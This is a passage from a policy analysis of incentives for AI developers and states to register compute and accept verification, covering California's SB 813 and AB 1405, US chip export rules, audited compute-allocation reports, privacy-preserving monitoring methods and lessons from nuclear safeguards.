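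In the opening example, with a detection chance of 0.3, the developer registers without any benefit. If the authority also asks for detailed records of the developer's work and l rises from 5 to 15, the inequality requires a benefit of at least 7 to keep the developer registered. Inspecting members more closely does not by itself help find clusters outside the regime, so p stays the same. Without a new benefit, the authority learns more about the members who remain but loses this developer.

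An authority can keep l low by asking for less information at first. Baker and colleagues note that declarations of who owns compute are less directly useful to competitors or adversaries than other kinds of declaration. The authority could therefore start by asking for the location and number of chips, and ask about their use only where the answer matters.

Falling thresholds make that restraint harder to maintain. At a run threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the authority can clear a cluster of 1,000 H100s just by counting its chips. If the threshold falls to 10^24 FLOP, the authority would have to ask what the same chips were doing. A lower run threshold can thus increase l for an owner that has changed nothing. Similarly, a lower cluster threshold brings in owners that are less likely to be detected and find compliance more burdensome.

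Technology may reduce the loss. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a way both sides could trust. The records would be raw evidence for later checks on how the chips were used. The design is still schematic, and the paper does not cover undeclared clusters. If the device worked without exposing secrets, it would lower l for members but leave p unchanged for everyone else.

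Daley wants monitoring systems to meet a standard he calls "filterability". Such a system should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He points to recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that the approach would work against a hostile state. Some leakage is unavoidable, and no such safeguard can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

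Making disclosure less burdensome won't persuade a state to register if it expects to win by staying ahead. Daley proposes that the United States and China warn each other of large training runs, and assumes that both would rather avoid surprises than gain a short lead. But if one of them expects its lead to become permanent, early warning would weaken that advantage by giving its rival time to respond. That advantage is part of v in the inequality, so the leader could be better off outside even if monitoring were perfectly private.

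## What developers are offered for accepting verification

In the previous section's invented example, a secretive developer with a 5% chance of detection would register only for a benefit worth at least 12% of its yearly budget. Lawmakers in California have tried to offer developers protection in court, and the US government has offered easier access to chips. Researchers have proposed giving companies a way to prove how they use their compute. None of these offers is large now, and the most valuable one ended in November 2026.

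### Protection in court

California considered giving developers strong legal protection but enacted a weak form of it. In September 2026 the governor signed two connected laws. Under SB 813, a state agency will recognise expert AI auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors.

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general appoint private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the claimant proves it. The defence would not have applied to claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objects that immunity weakens a company's reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. It also points out that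 the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, and that applicants would have audited their own independence from the industry.

A later draft replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Lawmakers then dropped the presumption too. By June 2026, the bill would have set up a state commission to write audit standards but offered developers no protection in court, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

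The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can therefore count the audit as evidence but still find against the developer.

A hypothetical example shows how much value the bill lost. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of being sued each year, would normally lose half of such cases, and each loss would cost it 60% of its yearly budget. Its expected loss is 3% of its budget a year.

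| Version of SB 813 | Effect in court | Assumed chance of losing | Expected yearly loss | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certificate defeats the claim | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| Later draft | Court presumes reasonable care | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Final law | Court may weigh the audit | 45% | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Even full immunity is worth only 3 of the 12 units the secretive developer needs. It would be worth all 12 to a developer with a 40% yearly chance of being sued, so this benefit appeals most to the companies whose models are most likely to hurt people. The bill's supporters had a partial answer to this problem, which was that certifying bodies were supposed to demand "heightened care" and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. But that safeguard depends on the certifiers, and the committee's main worry was whether they would be independent.

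The final law requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The law doesn't certify developers, and they can operate without hiring such an auditor. The agency must also state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, so a developer can't advertise an audit as the state's approval.

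Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor who carries out a covered audit must give the developer a signed report. The report must include the results, the evidence for them, remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate, and an account of what the auditor could not examine. The law does not require anyone to publish it. A covered audit examines the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering with the state.

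Developers can already buy audits, so the law mainly adds some assurance that the auditor is competent. A report can also hurt the developer, because the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, and someone who obtained them in a lawsuit could show that the company knew about a deficiency and ignored it. The law is therefore more attractive to developers who intend to fix what the auditor finds.

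Neither law offers developers preference in state contracts, cheaper insurance or help with security. An insurer could charge less after a good report, but the laws don't require it to. They also don't require auditors to count chips, so a developer could obtain an excellent report on its models while owning a cluster that no authority has on record.

### Access to chips

Chips are a stronger inducement because a developer can't train a model without them. An exporter normally needs a licence to send restricted chips abroad. In 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, opened its "validated end-user" programme to data centres. According to BIS, four government departments reviewed each data-centre operator, and those that passed could receive chips under a standing authorisation. Under BIS's published rules, a refusal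 created no new licence requirement and did not stop an applicant from receiving chips under ordinary licences.

The government made the offer much more valuable in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the computing power that companies in dozens of "middle-tier" countries, such as India and Poland, could import. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculates that a certified company in one of these countries could import more than six times that country's entire quota. Companies without the certificate had to compete for what remained of that quota.

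According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a second certificate let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries under a single authorisation. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and report to the government.

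An operator without a certificate loses easier access to chips whether or not anyone inspects it, so this incentive, unlike a fine, doesn't depend on detection. Smuggling weakens the incentive, since an operator that can buy diverted chips has less need of a certificate. But a company that needs 100,000 new chips and a manufacturer's support would find official supply hard to replace.

The offer gave small operators almost no reason to join. A separate exception in the same rule let exporters send any one recipient up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of chip speed, each year. That is about 1,700 H100s. A laboratory that wanted 16 or 80 chips could have bought them without a certificate, so the programme would not have put the small clusters described in earlier sections on any register.

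The programme has ended. The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and a new rule formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the data-centre authorisation among the provisions the new rule removes.

US export rules still offer some access to advanced chips in exchange for information. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). For the United Arab Emirates, an exception covers transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

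The new rule also requires a licence when an exporter knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a conversion that puts this limit at about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the EU's threshold for training runs and more than nine times the limit in the draft treaty.

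To buy chips without a licence, a data centre must now be able to show who its customers are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters are expected to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether companies from the restricted countries own or control any of its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before selling.

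Whether this is a benefit depends on what the company had before. An American company in Malaysia that files monthly reports keeps the licence-free supply it already had, so for that company the rule mainly adds a risk of losing it. The inequality in the previous section gives the same result whether a company is gaining access or keeping it, but the difference may matter politically, because companies are more likely to welcome a new privilege than a condition on an old one.

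The threat of losing future chips works poorly on developers who already have enough. If chip requirements fall threefold each year (g = 3), a capability that takes 750 chips this year takes 250 next year and about 83 the year after. A developer interested only in that capability could stop buying chips. Access to new chips remains valuable to leading companies, which always want more compute, but as methods improve it becomes a weaker incentive for the owner of a small existing cluster to join.

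### Proof of how a company uses its chips

Some companies might join so that others believe what they say about their compute use. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes that frontier companies regularly report what share of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports. A company that had moved most of its chips from research to serving customers could then prove it.

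A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how this could work. For every job on its chips, the company would record the chip-hours, the chip type, who ran the job and, where relevant, the model and data. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by whether they made AI more capable. The company would convert the chip-hours from different chips to a common unit and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks.

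In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes its AI more capable and 19% for serving customers. Another 2% serves customers but also produces training data, so 66% in total advances the company's AI. In a second example, a company that has slowed down uses 20% of its compute to advance its AI and 51% to serve customers.

The published report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company says don't advance capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 5% of the compute in this category is mislabelled, and readers can always recognise a mislabelled project from its description, they would have a 79% chance of finding one in a sample of 30. If 1% is mislabelled, the chance is 26% for a single report, but above 99.9% over a year of fortnightly reports with fresh samples. The chances would be lower in practice, because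 Dean and Larsen admit that there is no crisp line between research that advances capabilities and research that doesn't.

This proof could be very valuable to a company that would slow down only if its rivals did. Suppose that each of two companies would gain 10 units if both slowed down but lose 15 if it slowed down alone. If one company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will slow down as promised, it expects to lose 2.5 units by slowing down. If audited reports raise its confidence to 90%, it expects to gain 7.5.

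A company that is confident its rival has slowed down is still tempted to cheat. If racing ahead is worth 12 units, the company does better by cheating than by keeping its word. The reports reduce this temptation only if the rival notices and responds before the cheater gains much, which is a good reason to publish them every two weeks instead of every year.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Companies face no legal penalty for staying out, so the accord has to attract them through what they gain by joining. A member that wants its rivals to join has to show them that it is keeping its own promises, and audited compute reports are one way to do that.

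Most of this is a club benefit, since proof is worth more when rivals also provide it. Some of the value may exist even if they don't. Dean and Larsen expect a duty to publish to prompt companies to check themselves, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't making false statements. They therefore suggest including the figures first in the safety plans that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports, where a false statement carries more serious liability.

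Owners of small clusters would gain little. A university with 80 chips has no rival that wants to know how it divides them, yet it would have to log every job. A developer training a prohibited model would gain nothing, because the proof would reveal the training.

The reports would also be too imprecise for some purposes. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would fail if a company were determined to mislead its auditors, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, auditors could misclassify about 100,000 H100e at a company with 1.7 million, the amount OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. An auditor could easily distinguish a company that uses 66% of its compute for capabilities from one that uses 20%, but could not rule out a training run of 10^26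 FLOP.

Lifland recognises that auditors must also confirm that a company has no compute they don't know about, so the disclosures can't replace a register of chips.

### Checks that reveal less

An authority can also attract developers by reducing what they lose by joining. The secretive developer in the previous section needed 12 units mainly because it expected to lose 15 by disclosing its plans. If checks that better protected its secrets cut that loss to 5, while extra equipment raised its compliance cost from 2 units to 4, it would need only 4. That is a reduction of 8 units, compared with the 0.3 units of legal protection under California's final law.

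One possible check measures electricity instead of reading code. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a cable, to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing to an AI chip during training, inference and idle time. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to only the idle and inference recordings, which represented the work an operator had declared and was allowed to do. The model flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of prohibited training.

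It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also used it to monitor continuously for training hidden among declared inference. It detected all 188 episodes, typically within about three seconds, and raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results are impressive for a small experiment, but one false alarm is too few to establish a rate. By standard statistical methods, the true rate could be anywhere from one in about 1.6 hours to one in about 350 hours. If each chip produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 1,000 chips would produce over 2,700 a day. A verifier would need a rule for combining alarms, such as investigating only when many chips raise one together. This might work well because a large training run uses many chips at once, while false alarms may be scattered, but the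 experiment did not test it.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of declared idle time, so the omission was obvious. A corrupted recording is more dangerous, because the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. The verifier would therefore have to supervise the initial recording, even if it could later measure the current from outside without the operator's help.

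The network device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* protects secrets differently. It would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and calculate hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of all the data that passes through. The operator would keep the data, and the verifier would receive only the hashes, from which it could not practically reconstruct the data. Later, the verifier could pick some hashes and have the operator send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the verifier.

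The design also lets the operator monitor the verifier, which addresses an owner's fear that inspectors will take more than they need. Passive splitters in the optical fibre would give the operator a copy of every signal the verifier received, so the operator could confirm that only the hashes had left the building. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

The verifier would need to check only a small sample of the records. If 0.1% were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the data centre handled. The inventors expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. But the operator would have to store the original data for as long as the agreement required, and someone would have to watch the building for other connections. The device could mean that developers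 lose less by disclosing information, but it could also make compliance more expensive.

Neither method finds an undeclared cluster, but both could make declaration less costly for owners who fear exposure.

### Paying those who would have come anyway

Any benefit will go partly to developers who would have registered without it. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cluster owners with equal budgets would register without a subsidy, and that a subsidy of 4 units each persuades another 100. The authority pays all 900, so each additional registration costs it 36 units, nine times the subsidy.

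That may still be worthwhile. The number of unregistered clusters falls from 200 to 100, so inspectors making 50 random visits a year would reach half of them instead of a quarter. The objection is also much weaker for benefits that cost the authority little per member, such as greater privacy during checks or the right to use an audit as evidence in court.

Some leading companies ask for verification. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold. Offering Anthropic an incentive to accept such testing would change little. California's agency must avoid duplicate audits where practicable, so a company that needs an audit under the Illinois law may qualify for California's small legal benefit with little extra work.

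Customs services face a similar problem with trusted-trader schemes, which give vetted importers faster clearance and fewer inspections. A low rate of violations among members doesn't prove that a scheme works, because careful importers are more likely to join. A compute authority could get better evidence by admitting eligible owners in random order for the first year and comparing those admitted with those still waiting.

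Fewer inspections could also be a useful reward for registered clusters. In the earlier example, 109 clusters stayed off the register, and 50 random visits a year gave each a 46% chance of a visit. If the authority moved another 50 visits from trusted members to unregistered clusters, that chance would rise to 92%. However, a member could use its registered chips for a forbidden run while inspectors were elsewhere. Continuous checks such as Kimpson's would make the reward safer, because the authority could visit a member less often and still monitor what its chips were doing.

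### Advantages for large firms and for good paperwork

Large firms can usually claim a benefit more easily because an audit takes a smaller share of their budgets. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, has raised a concern that audits are costly, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 1405. SB 813 lets the agency consult start-ups but does not subsidise their audits.

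The export rules favour some companies for reasons unrelated to how they behave. American companies are exempt from the licence requirement in the five countries mentioned above, but local competitors with equally good records are not. The new rule also gives easier treatment to "authorized" chip designers, and Holland & Knight warns that designers based in Israel, among other places, cannot qualify for that status. The government may have security reasons for these distinctions, but an operator has less incentive to submit to checks if its nationality already determines the outcome. A regime meant to attract the owners of hidden clusters should offer its benefits to any owner who passes the same test.

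A company may also learn to satisfy auditors without becoming any safer. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a hearing on AB 1405 that the bill was premature because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality. The final law partly addresses this concern by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

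Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because they want their clients to hire them again. SB 813 forbids its recognised auditors to accept fees that depend on the result, and AB 1405 stops auditors from reviewing their own work. An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars the individuals who carry out an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in it.

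Checks based on physical measurements are harder to pass with paperwork alone. If a company's logs show that 1,000 chips spent a week answering customers' questions, the current those chips drew should be consistent with that work. An authority could require this check for the more valuable benefits, such as licence-free chips, and ask for only a short form from owners who want nothing in return.

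## What states are offered, and the nuclear precedent

Every offer to developers depends on a government to keep the register, inspect clusters and collect fines. A government has few of these powers outside its own territory. Another state can host clusters that their owners have moved abroad, exempt its own laboratories from registration, or build a cluster in secret. A company hiding 5,000 chips risks being discovered by the tax office or the electricity supplier, but a state can give orders to both.

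Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, they estimate that the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Those estimates concern the frontier, but many more states matter for a fixed capability, because the compute it requires falls over time. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today needs 8,000 H100s running for a year. If the requirement falls threefold each year, about 890 H100s could do the same in a year of training two years from now. At 2025 prices, 890 chips cost about $28 million, which almost any government could afford.

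### Four proposals

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes an explicit exchange. Member states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and together keep dangerous models away from non-members. The states that gain most from AI would pay for the benefits, and the recipients would help decide what they get. This could include subsidised use of AI models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training for local experts, or cash. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software.

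*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that would certify states whose oversight of AI met common standards, much as existing bodies check national oversight of aviation. Members could refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified states and stop selling those states AI chips. The main benefit of certification is therefore access to other members' markets, which is worth little until several large economies have joined.

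*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that states could share: resources such as computing power and data, access to AI systems, and the money AI earns. It also lists motives for sharing, including economic growth, poorer countries' wish to control their own technology, and stronger partnerships on AI governance. These motives can conflict. A country that wants control will ask for its own chips, while a supplier worried about misuse will prefer to offer a service it can switch off.

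The MIRI draft offers states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would add sanctions and visa bans where those incentives are too weak.

| Proposal | What members gain | What outsiders or violators may lose |
|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | AI services, expertise or cash | Advanced chips and software |
| Trager and colleagues | Access to members' markets | Those markets, and possibly chips |
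| Dennis and colleagues | Resources, AI access or income | Depends on the agreement |
| Scher and colleagues | Security and AI infrastructure | Chips, trade and visas |

Most of these benefits are subsidies or club benefits that have little value on their own. The largest benefit expected in the MIRI draft is protection from a catastrophe, but states that don't join would be protected too, so this gives a state no reason to join if others will do the work. Members can, however, withhold military protection from outsiders. Many historians think American security guarantees helped to persuade West Germany and Japan not to build nuclear weapons.

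A benefit can also reduce the number of clusters that need registering. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises the US government to support access to useful AI applications abroad, partly so that fewer countries want advanced computing capacity of their own. A health ministry that can use a good foreign model may have no reason to buy 1,000 chips. Such access won't satisfy a government that wants the chips for its army or fears the supplier will cut it off.

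The proposals also differ in how much they would reveal about small clusters. O'Keefe would have members monitor the companies that use the most cloud computing, leaving most developers unmonitored. That works while only the largest developers can reach a dangerous capability. As the compute requirement falls, a state could comply with the agreement and still have no record of smaller clusters that can reach it. Trager's proposal covers civilian AI, so a state could be certified while keeping an undeclared military cluster. O'Keefe recognises the same difficulty and thinks his scheme would work best if private companies did most of the advanced development.

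### How nuclear safeguards worked

O'Keefe named his proposal after "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. The nearest legal precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Members other than the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and provides for the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

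Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it. Operators keep accounts, and inspectors count items, take samples, and use seals and cameras to check that nothing has moved between visits. The central calculation is simple:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The same calculation works for chips. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships out 500, inspectors should find 11,500. If they count 11,480, 20 are missing. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they come in whole units with serial numbers, while a plant that processes uranium always has some measurement error.

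The IAEA also needs to know how much missing material would be serious. It uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as the approximate amount a state would need to make a first bomb. These quantities serve as the nuclear system's threshold and have stayed the same for decades.

Accounts of this kind can show that declared material is still where it should be, but they contain nothing about material the state never declared.

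### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same centre, which inspectors did not visit, and building a much larger plant at Tarmiya. The agency had the formal power to request special inspections but did not use it to look for undeclared sites. It discovered the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers and a defector helped them understand what Iraq had built.

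Iraq had also planned to misuse declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from IAEA-safeguarded research-reactor fuel, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied for civilian use. The war interrupted the work, but the plan shows how a benefit supplied for peaceful use can become a state's quickest route to a prohibited purpose.

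North Korea shows that a state can join a treaty in return for a benefit and still not comply with it. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, after the Soviet Union promised it nuclear power reactors, but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Inspectors soon found that its declaration did not match their samples. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

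The IAEA's board responded to the failure in Iraq by approving a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, workshops that make specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also swab surfaces to test for tiny particles of uranium. The purpose is to check that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct.

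More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but acceptance is voluntary. Iran applied it for several years and stopped in 2021. The wider inspections also increase the fear of spying, so the protocol lets a state arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment that would reveal commercial secrets.

A compute agreement could require similar information about chip imports, server assembly and data-centre construction, and include a right to inspect places that a state has not declared. The MIRI draft would provide for much of this from the start, including challenge inspections and continuous physical access to monitored chips, rather than adding it after a case like Iraq's showed that a list of declared sites is insufficient.

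Delay would do far more harm with AI than it did with uranium. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the approval of the model protocol. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, it falls about 730-fold in six years, and a capability that needed the 8,000 H100s in the earlier example would need only 11. A cluster that small would be below even the MIRI draft's registration limit.

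### Whether nuclear assistance spread weapons

Critics of the nuclear bargain argue that its benefits make weapons easier to build. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested this with more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. Comparing countries over time, he found that those that had received help were more likely to start a weapons programme or build a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. The pattern held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann argues that this is because civilian help lowers the cost of a weapons programme and makes leaders more confident that it will succeed.

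A government already considering a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help, so the help may be a sign of its intentions rather than their cause. Statistical controls for wealth and security threats reduce this problem, but no control can account for a leader's secret intentions. There have also been few weapons programmes, so a few governments' decisions can change the result.

Many of the agreements Fuhrmann studied had nothing to do with the NPT. India, one of his case studies, has never joined the treaty and took the plutonium for its 1974 test from a reactor that Canada had supplied. His study is therefore better evidence about nuclear aid in general than about aid given in exchange for inspections.

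*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) comes closer to the bargain itself by studying the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. Much of that programme supports medicine, farming and other work far removed from weapons. The paper separates these projects from those related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and processing reactor fuel. States that received more help with the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) likewise links the most sensitive transfers, such as enrichment plants and weapon designs, to states acquiring weapons.

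Miller (2017) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that these programmes give a state skills useful for building weapons, but argues that they also attract the attention of foreign intelligence services and make sanctions more painful, because the state depends on foreign fuel and equipment.

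These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a cooperation agreement, a fuel-cycle project and a working power programme are different things. They suggest that suppliers should worry most about help that brings a state close to building a weapon, and that a state's continuing dependence on its suppliers can offset some of the risk. None of them shows how many states would have sought weapons if the treaty had offered no civilian help. Without that help, some states might have stayed outside the treaty and its inspections, so it could have been worth offering even if it slightly raised the risk among members.

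Giving a state access to a finished medical AI model resembles the IAEA's help with hospitals, while giving it access to a large cluster resembles help with the fuel cycle. The analogy is imperfect because chips used to run a medical model can later be used to train other models, whereas a hospital's radiation source can't be turned into an enrichment plant.

### Delivered chips and remote access

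O'Keefe warns that a state could leave the agreement and keep any benefits it had received. How serious this is depends on the form of those benefits.

| Benefit | What a state keeps if it leaves |
|---|---|
| Use of a finished model | The answers it has already received |
| Remote computing capacity | Any models it trained and copied |
| Training for local experts | Their skills |
| A copy of a model's parameters | The model |
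| Delivered chips | The chips, until they wear out |

Suppose a state receives 10,000 H100s and leaves after two years. If the chips last five years and run at 40% utilisation, they can still perform about 3.75 × 10^26 operations, nearly four times California's threshold for a training run. Expulsion would stop new deliveries, but the state would keep the chips it already had. The supplier could limit how many it kept by delivering 2,000 chips a year instead of 10,000 at once, so that a state that left after the first year would keep a fifth as many.

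If even 1% of the 10,000 chips went missing, a hidden cluster of those 100 chips could perform about 1.25 × 10^24 operations in a year, which is above the MIRI draft's limit for a training run. Larger deliveries make membership more attractive but also increase the number of chips that inspectors must account for.

With remote access, the chips stay in a data centre under the supplier's control. The supplier can check what the chips are doing and end the service if a member breaks the rules. It would still have to distinguish permitted use from training, since a member can train a forbidden model on rented chips. A state could also distil a strong model into one of its own, which it would keep after the service ended.

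Remote access to computing power can disappear quickly, as the United States showed with a licence requirement that took effect on 19 November 2026. An Institute for Progress analysis, reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, attributes about 24% of China's AI computing resources to remote access abroad and another 22% to smuggled Nvidia chips. After the rule took effect, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reportedly abandoned a $150 million lease of data-centre capacity in Indonesia, and the rule could delay the next model from another developer, Zhipu AI. Some distributors reportedly went further than the rule required, refusing to sell chips to companies that rented any computing power to Chinese businesses.

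The same rule could not recall the smuggled chips. If China lost all its remote access and nothing else changed, the smuggled share of its compute would rise from 22% to about 29%.

The episode also shows why a state might not value remote access highly. The United States withdrew it for reasons unrelated to any verification agreement with China, since there was none. Suppose a state expects a 20% chance each year of losing a service for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. It can then expect an average of five years of access, or 20 years if the yearly chance is 5%. A supplier that wants remote access to work as a reward therefore has to bind itself, for example by agreeing that only a finding by an international panel can end the service.

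A state that doubts such promises will try to become independent. Korea JoongAng Daily reports fears that the restrictions will strengthen Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. That would weaken any bargain based on access. O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and his proposal relies on their ability to exclude others. The Match Act, a bill in Congress, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment destined for China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

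A delivered chip could become more like a remote service if it needed permission to run. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act would help authorities locate a diverted chip but not turn it off. Licences would reduce what a state keeps when it leaves the agreement, but they would also let the licensing government disable a member's data centres during an unrelated dispute. Few states would accept that unless the agreement limited how the licences could be used.

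### Where uranium and chips differ

Enrichment technology has improved, and modern centrifuge plants are harder to find because they use much less electricity than older types. But a bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material, and publishing a better method doesn't make an existing uranium stockpile more useful. In AI, better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability every year.

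A state with nuclear power stations needs fuel for as long as they operate, so the threat of having it cut off lasts. The threat of losing future chips weakens over time for a state that wants only a fixed AI capability, as it does for a developer, but not for a state that must run AI services for a large population.

One of the best tools nuclear inspectors have is laboratory detection of the particles that enrichment leaves behind, which works even years later. Training a model leaves no comparable residue in the building, so inspectors of AI clusters depend on records and on monitoring the chips while they run. A trained model is also easy to copy, so by the time inspectors find a cluster, copies of the model may already be elsewhere.

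O'Keefe also points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Civilian users can often manage without highly enriched uranium, but a ban on large clusters would affect hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses. States therefore have more to gain from an agreement that gives them legal access to chips. They also have more innocent reasons to own the chips, so inspectors can infer much less about intent from possession.

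### China, the United States and tracking

China and the United States own most of the chips that an agreement would need to cover, and neither is likely to join for the subsidies that might attract a smaller state. Each would mainly want assurance about the other, but current chip tracking assures only one side. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as "backdoors" that give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies this.

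Outsiders can't easily test the regulator's suspicion, but China has good reason to dislike the arrangement even if the software is harmless. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which supports American government audits, already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Chinese inspectors have no similar access to American clusters. Foster's plan for operating licences will also make it harder to persuade Beijing that tracking will stop at location. A treaty could use similar measurements, but both sides would need to examine the software and receive the results.

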